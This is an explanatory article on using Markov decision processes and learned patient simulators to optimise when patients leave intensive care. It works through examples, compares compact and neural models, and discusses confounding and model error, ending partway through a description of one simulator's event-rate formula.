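# Learned patient simulators for optimising intensive-care discharge decisions, and the risk of model error

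## The intensive-care discharge decision and how it is modelled

Discharge from intensive care is the transfer of a patient out of an intensive care unit (ICU), usually to a general ward, where staff take fewer measurements and each nurse looks after more patients. *The current state of intensive care unit discharge practices* (Hiller, Burisch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of ICU staff in 40 countries. The most common answer for daytime staffing was two patients per nurse in intensive care and six to ten on the ward. The most common answer for the ward at night was ten to twenty.

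A discharge policy is a rule that uses a patient's recorded condition to decide whether to keep them in intensive care or discharge them. Researchers have computed such policies from hospital records for years, using small mathematical models of how patients improve and decline. Newer work trains neural networks on similar records to simulate a patient's entire clinical course. A computer could search for a good policy in such a simulator without exposing patients to trial and error, but the resulting policy may also reflect the simulator's errors, which could harm patients when the policy is used.

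### What early and late discharge cost

Doctors usually judge which patients are ready to leave during a ward round at a fixed time of day, with little formal guidance, according to *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* (McWilliams, Lawson and colleagues, 2019). The ICU clinician on duty usually makes the final decision. The often-repeated claim that only about half of units have a discharge protocol comes from Hiller and colleagues' survey, where 49% of respondents reported admission and discharge guidelines in their hospital and 36% reported specific discharge criteria in their own unit. These figures are rough because only 85 of the 219 participants answered those questions, and nearly half of all participants worked in Germany.

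A patient who leaves intensive care too early may deteriorate on the ward and die there or have to return. *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean readmission rate of 7% in recent studies, with a range from 4% to 14%. *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan* (Ohbe, Sasabuchi and colleagues, 2025) followed 552,545 patients and found that 4.0% returned to intensive care during the same hospital stay, 0.9% within two days. Of those who returned, 21.4% died in hospital.

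Readmission rates miss the patients, sometimes many, who die on the ward without returning to intensive care. Ohbe and colleagues left these patients out of their main analysis. In *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU* (2025), 10.6% of the 1,190 ICU survivors returned to intensive care and a further 16.1% died on the ward. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) studied an American cohort of 82,480 admissions and found that 7.4% died in the ICU and 12.7% died after leaving it, within 90 days. Most modelling studies therefore define an unsuccessful discharge as one followed by either readmission to intensive care or death within a set period, often 30 days.

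None of these figures measures the harm of early discharge. In *Readmissions to a Surgical Intensive Care Unit* (2025), hospital mortality was 27.1% among readmitted patients and 1.48% among the rest, but the two groups probably differed before anyone left the unit. In the Japanese data, the patients who later returned already had worse organ function on the day of discharge, and some of them would have died even if they had stayed in the unit.

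Staying in the ICU too long is expensive and can harm patients. Heo and colleagues list stress on patients and families, complications of treatment and hospital-acquired infections, and McWilliams and colleagues add slower physical rehabilitation. A delayed discharge also keeps the bed from the next patient who needs it. In Ireland, patients whom doctors had cleared for the ward more than four hours earlier took up 9.4% of all ICU bed days in 2024, according to the *Irish National ICU Audit Summary Report on 2024 data* from NOCA, the country's clinical audit office. In New South Wales, the Agency for Clinical Innovation (ACI) linked transfer delays of more than six hours in 2017 to the loss of 33 beds and a cost of A$77.42 million.

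Much of this delay comes from full wards, which no discharge policy can fix. Pressure on ICU beds has the opposite effect and leads to earlier discharge. *Association Between Nighttime Discharge from the Intensive Care Unit and Hospital Mortality* (2015) reviews earlier research that found more deaths and readmissions among patients who left when the unit was crowded. When a patient left therefore depends on the state of the hospital as well as the patient's condition, which makes the records harder to learn from.

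### Discharge as a Markov decision process

Anna, an invented patient, is 64 and was admitted to intensive care with pneumonia. On her third day she is breathing without a ventilator and is fully awake, but her heart rate is 104 and her haemoglobin is a little low. A strict checklist would keep her in intensive care. McWilliams and colleagues tested one with 15 criteria, including a heart rate between 60 and 100, that was designed to let nurses discharge clear cases without a doctor. Most patients who were ready to leave failed at least one criterion, as Anna would. Only 1.1% of them in the American cohort and 6.6% in the Bristol cohort met all 15.

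The usual mathematical description of her situation is a Markov decision process. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care*, set it up as follows. Time advances in steps of 12 hours. At each step the patient is in one of a limited set of states, such as "recovering, still needs oxygen", and the available actions are to keep her or to discharge her. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The designers estimate them by counting: of all the recorded half-days that patients spent in Anna's state and then stayed on, what fraction led to each other state? Costs attach to every further half-day in the unit and to an unsuccessful discharge. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the value of a state is the total cost to expect from there onwards. (Lower is better here;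 other authors use rewards and reverse the sign.)

The word "Markov" names an assumption, that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Given that assumption, the lowest achievable expected cost $J(x)$ from state $x$ satisfies a Bellman equation, which in simplified form is

$$J(x)=\min\Big\{\,c+\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,\text{keep})\,J(x'),\;\; p(x)\,L\,\Big\}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of another 12 hours, $P(x'\mid x,\text{keep})$ is the chance of moving to state $x'$ if she stays, $p(x)$ is the chance that discharge from $x$ is unsuccessful, and $L$ is the penalty for an unsuccessful discharge. The left term inside the braces is the cost of keeping her and then acting as well as possible, and the right term is the cost of discharging her now. Lejarza and colleagues also include a reward for success and a discount factor, which shrinks later costs and is used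 mainly to make the equation easier to solve.

In an invented example, each half-day in intensive care carries a penalty of 1 and an unsuccessful discharge a penalty of 40. If Anna leaves now, the chance of failure is 12%, so the expected penalty is 0.12 × 40 = 4.8. If she stays another half-day, she has a 70% chance of becoming stable, with an expected future penalty of 2; a 20% chance of not changing; and a 10% chance of getting worse, with an expected future penalty of 12. The expected penalty for keeping her until her state changes is then $J = 1 + 0.7(2) + 0.2J + 0.1(12)$, which gives $J = 4.5$. This is less than 4.8, so the optimal policy keeps her.

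If the estimated chance of failure had been 11% instead of 12%, the expected loss from discharge would have been 4.4 and the policy would have sent her to the ward. It would also have done so if crowding had doubled the penalty for a half-day in the ICU. That penalty reflects a decision about priorities, since somebody has to decide how many ICU days a death or a readmission is worth. Simha and colleagues decline to set that exchange rate and report mortality and length of stay separately. The chance of failure is a matter of fact, and a model error of one percentage point would be enough to reverse the advice.

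### A decision that ends the measurements

The discharge decision is an optimal stopping problem, in which one action continues a process and the other ends it. If Anna stays in intensive care tonight, her doctors can decide again tomorrow. Discharge is final in the model, but in reality she may return as an emergency, perhaps too late.

Simha and colleagues centre their work on a further difficulty with discharge, which is that detailed recording stops when the patient leaves. In the unit, staff chart Anna's pulse and breathing about once an hour, but on the ward many of those measurements stop or become sparse. A model can therefore track her condition step by step during her stay, but after discharge it has to predict an outcome, such as whether she was alive after 90 days, directly from her last ICU readings. The data are also unbalanced, because each stay contains many "keep" decisions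 and at most one "discharge" decision, which has the graver consequences.

### Compact states and learned simulators

A compact state model is a Markov decision process in which the designer chooses the states or uses a clustering algorithm to group similar patients into them. The model predicts the same future for every patient in a state. Suppose two patients have the same readings this morning, but yesterday one was much better and the other much worse. Unless the states include the recent trend, the model gives both patients the same chance of recovery. The designer can split the state in two, but each new state then has fewer recorded patients from whom to estimate transition probabilities.

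A learned simulator replaces this table of states with a generative model, normally a neural network, trained on patient records to produce possible future courses. Authors also call it a patient world model or a digital twin. Given the patient's measurements and treatments so far, with their times, the model outputs probabilities for what comes next. To simulate Anna's week, a program draws one possible next set of readings from those probabilities, adds it to her history, feeds the longer history back in, and repeats. The resulting patient course, built from the model's own outputs, is called a rollout. The program can produce a thousand rollouts of her week and end any of them early with a discharge.

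This makes the model more detailed, since yesterday's trend can now affect tomorrow's forecast. But nobody can read its assumptions from a table, as a doctor could when a model had a few dozen states and a percentage chance of moving between them.

### What will happen, and what would happen

Both kinds of model learn from records of the clinicians' policy, meaning the decisions that doctors made. A model can predict very well what happens under that policy and still be wrong about what would happen under another.

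Heo and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network to predict readmission or death within seven days of leaving the ICU. It achieved an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for SWIFT, an older discharge score, on the same American data. (AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted or died than to one who did well; 0.5 is guessing.) But the network learned from the final readings before discharge, in patients who had survived the unit and whom doctors had decided to discharge. A low score for Anna on day three therefore means that people with readings like hers did well *when a doctor had judged them ready*, and her own doctor may be about to judge that she is not. Heo and colleagues suggest that the model could run at any point in a stay. This is technically possible, but at most of those points the doctor needs to know the risk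 of discharging a patient who may not be ready, which the model was not trained to estimate.

Part of this difficulty is confounding, the distortion that arises when something the model does not account for influences both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Suppose Anna's doctor hears that her cough is too weak to clear her chest, and keeps her in intensive care. The database contains her oxygen level and pulse but nothing about her cough. If other doctors decide the same way, then among recorded patients with her numbers, those who left early had stronger coughs, on average, than those who stayed. A model that compares the two groups will overestimate the benefit of early discharge, because some of the good results came from the stronger coughs. More records of the same kind do not help, because they also leave out cough strength.

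The data must also contain enough similar patients who received the decision being evaluated, a requirement called support, or positivity in statistics. As Simha and colleagues point out, doctors keep nearly all very sick patients and discharge nearly all very healthy ones, so the records contain almost no examples of the opposite choice for either group. A model will still produce a number for these patients, but it will be an extrapolation, and the number alone doesn't show this. The data offer better support for Anna's case because doctors disagree about patients like her, keeping some and discharging others.

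Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform using data collected under another policy. While the new policy and the doctors make the same decisions about a patient, the analyst can use the recorded course unchanged. Once their decisions differ, the analyst needs either similar patients whom doctors treated as the new policy would, or a model that simulates the rest of the stay. Both methods are less reliable when the data contain few such patients, and unrecorded confounders bias both.

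### The MIMIC databases

Most of the studies in this field use data from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, through two public databases called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). The older one, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), covers over forty thousand critical-care patients between 2001 and 2012, with roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, staff notes and dates of death. (Lejarza and colleagues give its size as over 400,000 patients, which is ten times too many.) The newer one, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people, with deaths traced for up to a year after the last hospital discharge. Because the two databases come from the same hospital and overlap in years, success on both is no evidence that a model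 would work elsewhere.

Some of the data a discharge model needs are missing or imprecise. To protect privacy, both databases shift each patient's dates by a different random amount, so researchers cannot work out how full the unit was when a doctor made a discharge decision. The time a patient left is also a poor guide to when the decision was made. In MIMIC-III, McWilliams and colleagues found a median gap of about six and a half hours between staff declaring a patient ready and the patient leaving.

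Analysts define readmission differently. According to the MIMIC-IV documentation, no systematic method perfectly separates an emergency return from a return after a planned procedure. Simha and colleagues, who kept every stay in MIMIC-IV, report that about 12% of discharged patients were back in intensive care within a day. Heo and colleagues used the same database but treated planned surgical returns as part of one continuous stay and excluded stays shorter than 24 hours. They found that 6.8% of discharges were unsuccessful within a week. A policy would face quite different odds depending on which definition it learned from.

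### Three approaches

Researchers disagree about what to build on this material. Lejarza and colleagues, who use a model with 400 patient states, represent the view that an optimal discharge policy should be computed from a small, explicit model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, want a learned simulator to replace such purpose-built models, but they have so far applied theirs to questions about beds, staff and transfers, not to when each patient should leave. Simha and colleagues would test rules that clinicians have written in advance before searching for the best policy, and would test them only where the data are sufficient to judge them.

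## The case for a small, explicit model of patient states

A compact state model fits on paper, so anyone who doubts its policy can check the states, transition probabilities and costs. Suppose a doctor thinks the policy sends patients like Anna to the ward too soon. She can look up Anna's state, the estimated chance that discharge will be unsuccessful, and the number of recorded patients behind that estimate. If it is based on only nine patients, she has a good reason to ignore the advice.

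A small model can also be solved exactly. With finitely many states and two actions, standard algorithms find an optimal policy for the model, whereas a search inside a large simulator usually ends with the best policy it happened to find. If the optimal policy of a compact model looks absurd, the fault must therefore lie in the states, the counts or the costs, all of which a reader can inspect. The policy is optimal only for the model, so it may be poor for real patients if the table misdescribes them.

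### A policy that fits in a sentence

Kreke (2007), in *Modeling Disease Management Decisions for Patients with Pneumonia-Related Sepsis*, studied when to send home patients whose pneumonia had led to sepsis, a dangerous overreaction of the body to infection. Discharge from the hospital usually comes later than discharge from intensive care, but the model has the same form. She measured health with the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems and runs from 0 to 24 (sickest). Her data covered 2,025 patients from a large American study, too few for 25 separate states, so she merged the scores into four groups: 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, and 8 or more.

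Kreke aimed to maximise the number of days a patient is alive in the 90 days after admission, with one decision per day, and solved the problem by working backwards from day 30. Everyone still in hospital on that day leaves, which fixes the value of each state. For day 29, the calculation compares expected survival after discharge with the expected survival from keeping the patient, which is one day plus the expected survival from day 30. It then repeats the comparison for each earlier day, back to day 1.

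For the 1,158 white patients aged 65 or over, the optimal policy is to discharge those with scores up to 3 on days 1 to 3, only those with scores of 0 or 1 on days 4 to 6, and everyone with a score below 8 from day 7. Kreke explains the strict middle period by the patients' histories. Anyone still in hospital on day 4 must have been sicker before, or they would already have been discharged under the policy. The pattern may also be an artefact of the model. To have enough data, Kreke held the transition probabilities constant within days 1–3, 4–7 and 8–29, and the policy changes at or next to the boundaries of those blocks.

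For the 242 patients under 45, one version of the model produces a policy that no doctor would follow. From day 4 to day 28, it discharges patients with scores of 4 to 7 and keeps healthier patients, with scores of 0 to 3. Kreke's checks roughly explain why. Expected survival after discharge should fall steadily as the score rises, but in this group it did not. She attributes such results to the size and make-up of the groups. A neural network trained on the same 242 patients could easily learn the same pattern, but there would be no four-row table where someone could notice it.

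The objective also includes no penalty for days in hospital, so the optimal policy discharges a patient only when the records imply that leaving improves survival. Some of that apparent benefit probably exists because doctors kept the patients they were worried about.

The approach can also handle a condition that the doctor cannot observe directly. In a second model, Kreke let the doctor order an imperfect blood test for an inflammatory molecule, at a cost. She found that the best time to order the test is when the doctor is considering discharge.

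### When another patient needs the bed

Kreke's model represents one patient at a time, so it leaves out the next patient who needs the bed. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run organisations, have built discharge models around the conflict between the two patients' needs.

Chan, Farias and colleagues (2012) asked which patient should leave when a new one arrives at a full ICU. A patient who leaves early and has to come back takes up a bed again, which makes the unit more crowded later. Their index policy scores each patient by the expected burden of discharging them now, and discharges the one with the lowest score. They calibrated the model with more than 5,000 patient stays. Lejarza and colleagues report that the policy cut the load from readmissions by nearly 30% compared with selected alternatives. Chan and colleagues also proved that the policy's readmission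 burden is never more than $\hat p+1$ times that of the best possible policy, where $\hat p$ measures how heavily the unit is used. If $\hat p$ were 0.5, for example, the burden would be at most 50% above the optimum. It is hard to imagine a comparable guarantee for a policy found using a neural network.

Shi, Helm and colleagues (2021), in *Timing It Right*, turned to general hospital wards and optimised how many patients to discharge each day, and which ones, by weighing the risk of readmission against crowding. They combined a Markov decision process with a separate statistical model of each patient's readmission risk, and installed the tool at a partner hospital. Lejarza and colleagues report that it lowered the readmission risk from 32% to 28% while lengthening the average stay from 3.33 to 3.55 days. (They describe it as an ICU study, which it was not.)

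The most complete of these models, from *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* (Bai, Fügener and colleagues, 2021), covers both admission and discharge in a German unit with 35 beds. Its state records how many low-severity and high-severity patients are in the unit, and whether someone has just arrived after planned surgery, from elsewhere in the hospital or by ambulance. The decisions are whether to admit the new patient and whether to discharge a current one early. Like many units, this one followed a short-sighted rule. It admitted everyone while beds were free and, once full, took whichever step seemed to do the least immediate harm.

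The optimal policy accounts for longer-term effects, so it may reserve beds for inpatients who suddenly deteriorate, or divert ambulances once the number of critical patients passes a threshold. In the model, it led to 21% fewer deaths from bed shortages than short-sighted rules did. When Bai and colleagues minimised lost money instead of harm to patients, expected mortality rose by nearly 50%. They note that a manager could print the policy and use it without any software.

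Because the model is so small, its weak points are easy to find. The hospital's data gave each patient's type of arrival and length of stay but not their severity, so the researchers searched for the probabilities that best reproduced the recorded lengths of stay. They also had no record of refused patients, and assumed that the unit had refused one in five. In the fitted model, a high-severity patient has a 0.24% chance per hour of leaving the unit, alive or dead, and a 0.14% chance of improving to low severity. So nearly two thirds of these patients leave without first becoming low-severity patients. An intensive-care doctor could work this out from the two published probabilities, and might well object to it.

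Bai and colleagues examine other researchers' models in the same way. An earlier admission model, by a different Li and colleagues from those who built the patient world model, implied that a unit should hold fewer beds in reserve as the day goes on. Bai and colleagues point out that this is an artefact, because the model stops at the end of the day and gives no value to beds still empty then.

These models can represent the whole unit because they describe each patient very crudely. With two severity levels, 35 beds and four possibilities for arrivals (including none), there are 2,664 possible states, which a computer can handle easily. With 400 possible states per patient, the number of ways to fill the same unit would have more than fifty digits. A designer who wants an exact solution therefore has to describe patients in less detail or leave out the other beds.

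### From hospital records to 400 states

The model by Lejarza and colleagues leaves out the other beds and follows one patient in much more clinical detail than the models above. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. All five authors were employees or contractors of Dascena, a company in Houston. They used MIMIC-III, and the stays in their patient table add up to 51,675.

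They summarised every 12-hour period of a stay with about thirty numbers, including blood pressure, oxygen levels, laboratory results, drugs, age and the time already spent in care. They usually averaged repeated measurements within a period, and carried the last measurement forward if a period had none. If the records listed no drug, they assumed the patient had received none.

They then sorted the periods into states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It treats each period as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and looks for 400 centres that make

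$$\sum_{i=1}^{400}\;\sum_{y\in Y_i}\lVert y-c_i\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $c_i$ is a centre and $Y_i$ the set of points nearest to it. In practice the computer starts from provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. Anna's state on Tuesday morning is then the number of the centre closest to her readings. Lejarza and colleagues settled on 400 as a compromise between clinical detail and having enough transitions to count in each state. The algorithm had no information about who died, yet death rates rose gradually from one region of the clusters to another. This suggests that the states do track how ill people are.

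For patients who stayed, the analysts simply counted the transitions between these states. The chance of an unsuccessful discharge needed more care. Lejarza and colleagues noticed that the clusters with the highest death rates had the *lowest* readmission rates. Many of those patients died in hospital and so never had the chance to return. A policy that counted only readmissions could have concluded that the sickest patients were the safest to send away. They therefore counted a death in hospital as a failed discharge from the patient's last recorded state:

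$$p(x)=\frac{\text{readmissions}+\text{deaths after discharge}+\text{deaths in hospital}}{\text{discharges}+\text{deaths in hospital}}$$

The risk of discharge includes readmissions and deaths within 30 days of leaving. Suppose doctors discharged 10 patients from a given state, one of whom came back, while 40 others in that state died in hospital. The uncorrected risk of discharge would be 10%. The correction adds the 40 hospital deaths to both the bad outcomes and the total, which raises the risk to 41 out of 50, or 82%, a far more sensible estimate for such a state.

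This makes the number of deaths important, and it looks too high. The patient table lists a death in hospital for 29.9% of stays. In Simha and colleagues' more recent data from the same hospital, about 20% of patients had died within 90 days, in the unit or after leaving it. If the model was also built with the 29.9% figure, it probably overstates the danger of discharge.

To check the probabilities, Lejarza and colleagues used them to predict how often each transition would occur in held-out records. They compared the predictions with the actual counts using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit was worst for unsuccessful discharges, the outcome that matters most, with a median of 0.845, against 0.947 for patients who stayed and 0.974 for successful discharges. Comparing counts is also a lenient test, because a few very common states can produce a high score even when the estimates for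 rare states are poor.

A second check, on how long patients remain in each state, is no evidence that real patients move between states without memory. The simulated times followed the pattern that a process without memory should produce, but the simulations used the model's own transition table, which has no memory by construction, so the result could hardly have been different.

### Solving the model

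In the main experiments, each period in the unit costs 1. A successful discharge costs nothing, and an unsuccessful one costs $g$ in every later period, for ever. The discount factor is 0.95, so each cost shrinks by 5% for every period of delay. A failure with $g=3$ therefore adds up to $3/(1-0.95)=60$, as much as sixty undiscounted half-days in intensive care. The Bellman equation becomes

$$J(x)=\min\Big\{\,1+0.95\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,\text{keep})\,J(x'),\;\;0.95\,p(x)\,\frac{g}{1-0.95}\Big\}$$

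For example, suppose that $g=3$ and a unit has two patient states. Discharge fails with probability 0.25 for a "recovering" patient and 0.10 for a "stable" one. In each period, a recovering patient who stays becomes stable with probability 0.5 and otherwise remains recovering. A stable patient who stays remains stable.

Discharging a stable patient costs 0.95 × 0.10 × 60 = 5.70. Keeping her for one more period first would cost 1 + 0.95 × 5.70 = 6.42, so she should go now. Discharging a recovering patient costs 0.95 × 0.25 × 60 = 14.25. If the unit instead waits until she is stable, the expected cost $W$ satisfies

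$$W=1+0.95\,(0.5\times 5.70+0.5\,W)$$

which gives $W\approx 7.06$. Waiting costs about half as much as discharging her at once, so the optimal policy waits, on average for two periods, or one day.

Anyone who doubts the inputs can check how much they affect the decision. If the true risk for a recovering patient were below about 12.4%, immediate discharge would be better. If the risk is kept at 25%, waiting is better unless the chance of improvement falls below about 3.5% per period. A doctor may not know whether that chance is 40% or 60%, but she can probably say that it is above 3.5%, which is enough to choose waiting.

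With 400 states this can't be done by hand, so Lejarza and colleagues used an algorithm called policy iteration. It starts with any policy, computes the cost of following that policy from every state, and then switches the action wherever a switch would lower the cost. If the starting policy in the two-state unit is to discharge everyone, the costs are 14.25 for recovering patients and 5.70 for stable ones. Keeping a recovering patient for one period and then discharging her would cost 1 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 5.70 + 0.5 × 14.25), or about 10.48. This is less than 14.25, so the action for "recovering" changes to "keep". The algorithm then recomputes the costs and finds 7.06 for that state. No further change would lower the cost, so the policy is optimal. For the full model, each round means solving 400 linear equations, which is easy for a computer. The algorithm is certain to finish because there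 are finitely many policies and each new one is better than the last.

### Results on past records

Lejarza and colleagues tested their policies on held-out records and repeated the whole procedure, including the clustering, with 50 random splits of the data. Once the policy and the doctors disagreed about a patient, the researchers simulated the rest of the stay using transition probabilities estimated from counts in the held-out records. The results are estimates from past data, partly produced by a model of the same kind as the one being tested, and no doctor in the study acted on the policy.

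| Penalty $g$ | Average stay, compared with clinicians' policy | Unsuccessful discharges, compared with clinicians' policy |
|---|---|---|
| about 2 | 0.88 days shorter | 2.00 percentage points lower |
| about 3 | 2.4 days longer | 2.83 percentage points lower |

The first row is more attractive because both figures improve. If this result held up in practice, a hospital would free beds and harm fewer patients. The second row improves safety but requires many more bed days. Compared with a penalty of 2, a penalty of 3 adds 328 days in intensive care per 100 patients and lowers the rate of unsuccessful discharges by a further 0.83 points.

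That rate counts only patients whom the policy discharges within their recorded stay, so it can fall simply because the policy keeps the risky ones longer. Lejarza and colleagues compared the policy with a rule that held back the same number of patients at random. The random rule gave about the same rate as the clinicians' policy, so the model was identifying patients who had a higher risk. But this doesn't establish that a longer stay would have helped them.

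At a penalty of 3, the optimal policy also had a lower total cost than the clinicians' policy. The upper end of its 95% range averaged 16.17, while the lower end of the range for the clinicians' policy was 18.36. Models with 350 and 450 clusters gave similar gaps. However, the clinicians had never tried to minimise this particular cost, so a policy designed to do so ought to do better on it.

### What the model leaves out

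A table of 400 states is much harder to read than Kreke's four. To explain their policy, Lejarza and colleagues trained another machine-learning model to imitate its decisions and listed the measurements that this second model relied on most. Several of these also helped predict the doctors' decisions, which is reassuring, but a ranking of measurements provides much less than the full transparency that makes small models attractive.

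The definitions, at least, are short enough to check, and some matter a great deal. The list of states omits death in the unit, so in this model a patient who stays can get worse but cannot die. Keeping someone for ever adds a loss of at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, while a failed discharge adds a loss of 60 when the penalty is 3. A death in the unit therefore counts for at most a third as much as a death on the ward, which favours keeping patients.

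Discounting also favours longer stays. Lejarza and colleagues write that it has no practical significance for this problem, but at 5% per half-day its effect is large. A failure ten days from now costs only 36% as much as one today, so postponing failures lowers the total cost. Take a patient who will not improve and whose discharge would fail with probability 0.4. Discharging her costs 22.8 and keeping her for ever costs 20, so the optimal policy never discharges her. Lejarza and colleagues acknowledge that a patient could in principle stay indefinitely. A hospital could fix both problems by adding a state for death and moving the discount factor closer to 1, but it would then have to recompute all the results.

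The model also takes treatment as given. Its only decision is whether the patient stays, and its transition probabilities reflect the care that doctors in Boston gave patients in each state between 2001 and 2012. A recommendation to keep a patient another day therefore assumes a day of that care. If a unit now takes patients off ventilators sooner, or has fewer nurses, its patients would receive different care from what the probabilities reflect. The probabilities also come from patients whom doctors had chosen to keep, who may differ from those whom the policy would keep.

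The policy ignores a patient's history, which is the weakness Lejarza and colleagues discuss most fully. The main tests left out patients who died in hospital. When the researchers applied the policy to those patients separately, they found that it may discharge someone who improves briefly, then deteriorates rapidly and dies. When the policy recommended discharge, these patients looked almost the same as survivors, but in the preceding periods they had been in states with higher death rates. Lejarza and colleagues suggest a "wait-and-see" period before each discharge, with a doctor reviewing the patient's history. They describe the policy as a proof of concept that would need clinical trials before use.

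They also suggest including a patient's history in the states, and evidence from learned simulators indicates that this history changes the forecast. But including it quickly increases the number of states in a compact model. Recording only the current and previous clusters would give 160,000 possible states, about three for every ICU stay in the data.

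## The case for a patient simulator learned from records

The designer of a compact model must decide in advance which parts of a patient's history to include, which Li and colleagues consider a serious weakness. A designer who later wants to add the number of days on a ventilator, for example, must redefine the states and estimate the transition probabilities again. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network on whole records, so that anything in a patient's history can affect the forecast, even if the designer didn't think of it.

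Some of the history that matters is much older than yesterday's readings. In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) based one test case on anthracyclines, cancer drugs that damage the heart as doses accumulate. They proved that, for their type of model, adding history never raises the lowest achievable training error, and lowers it whenever the expected course from the present state depends on that history. But the proof applies to the best possible model. A real network has to learn which parts of the history matter from a limited number of patients, and it may get some of them wrong.

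Irregular measurement times are also easier to handle. Lejarza and colleagues average measurements over 12 hours, so if Anna's blood pressure collapsed at two in the morning and recovered by six, her state would reflect only a slightly low average. Li and colleagues keep each reading with its time and do not fill in missing measurements.

The most ambitious claim for a learned simulator is that one model can answer many questions. Kreke needed one model for sending patients home, and Bai and colleagues needed another for managing beds. With a learned simulator, a researcher generates a few dozen possible futures for each patient and counts how many include a given event. If Anna returns to intensive care in 4 of 50 futures, her estimated risk is 8%, and the same 50 futures also give her chance of needing a ventilator tomorrow. As Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TWICE*, the answers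 are consistent with each other because a patient who dies in one simulated future cannot also leave the unit alive in it. Separate models for death and discharge can give inconsistent estimates.

### Generative models of patient records

*Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ETHOS, an early model of this kind. ETHOS turns each record in MIMIC-IV into a sequence of tokens, short codes that stand for a diagnosis, a drug, a test result or a gap in time. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns to predict the next token from those before it. Without training specific to readmission, ETHOS predicted returns to intensive care with an AUROC of 0.807, about as well as purpose-built models. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025)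 used at least 100 simulated futures per patient to estimate risks that change during a hospital stay, but they call the clinical impact uncertain. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to a week of care at a Tokyo hospital, with times to the minute, and the outcomes tested occurred about as often as predicted. The largest of these models comes from Epic, an American company that sells record systems to hospitals. It was trained on 118 million patients and generally matched or beat purpose-built models on 78 tasks, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025). Epic has suggested that the model could help determine whether an early discharge is safe, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight*. Twenty healthcare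 organisations are now validating the model, which Epic has renamed Curiosity, and the company plans to build it into its software in March 2027, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The field is young. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,455 literature records and found only 14 studies of models that met a strict definition of the term.

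TWICE is especially relevant to discharge because Lyu and colleagues trained it only on ICU patients, 127,332 from a health system in Massachusetts. They tested it on 19 predictions made 24 hours into a stay. With 50 simulated futures per patient, its average AUROC was 0.836, against 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional configurations, which had the advantage of training on each outcome separately. Compared with that configuration, TWICE's AUROC was 0.033 higher for predicting who would leave the unit and 0.024 lower for predicting who would die there. The opposite would be more useful for choosing discharge times, because a new policy would replace doctors' discharge decisions and would have to avoid deaths. TWICE is worse at predicting deaths partly because its simulated futures have a maximum length. Even after Lyu and colleagues doubled that length, only 70% of futures ran long enough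 to show whether the patient left hospital alive.

### The patient world model, step by step

Models like ETHOS and TWICE advance each patient separately, by the next time gap in that patient's sequence. In TWICE, one token covers every gap from 4 to 12 hours and moves the simulated clock forward by about 7 hours. This makes it awkward to simulate several patients in the same unit. If Anna needs a nurse at three o'clock, the simulation has to determine who else needs one then. Li and colleagues therefore designed a model that can forecast for any chosen time.

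The model's input is a grid with a column for each moment when staff recorded something. Each row is one of 64 state variables, such as heart rate, or one of 25 event types, such as the start of a treatment. The grid stores each measurement as one of ten bands, each covering a tenth of the values in the training data, and each event as its labels, such as the code of a drug. Most cells are empty. In training, a history could have at most 3,072 entries, so even this model does not keep everything. A patient with ten new entries an hour would reach the limit in about 13 days.

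Given this history, the model outputs the probabilities

$$p_\theta\left(x_{t+\Delta},\,e_{t+\Delta},\,m_{t+\Delta}\mid H_t,\,\Delta\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the patient's history up to time $t$, including any entries the simulation has added, and $\Delta$ is how far ahead to forecast, whether an hour or three days. The forecast gives the band of each state variable at that later time ($x$), which events occur and at what rates ($e$), and the events' labels ($m$). The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers in the network that training adjusts.

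The network is a six-layer transformer. One kind of calculation relates different variables at the same moment, because a fast pulse is more worrying when blood pressure is low. Another follows a single variable through time. To forecast events, the network also uses all the earlier entries in the grid.

For events, the network produces rates, which a formula turns into probabilities. Discharge and death compete, because whichever comes first ends the stay. If their rates are $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_M$ and remain constant over an interval $\Delta t$, the probability that discharge comes first within that interval is

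$$\left(1-e^{-(\lambda_D+\lambda_M)\,\Delta t}\right)\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_D+\lambda_M}$$

The first factor is the probability that Anna is discharged or dies, and the second is the share of that probability due to discharge. Suppose her rates are 0.40 per day for discharge and 0.02 per day for death. Over the next day, she has a 32.7% chance of being discharged, a 1.6% chance of dying and a 65.7% chance of still being in the unit.

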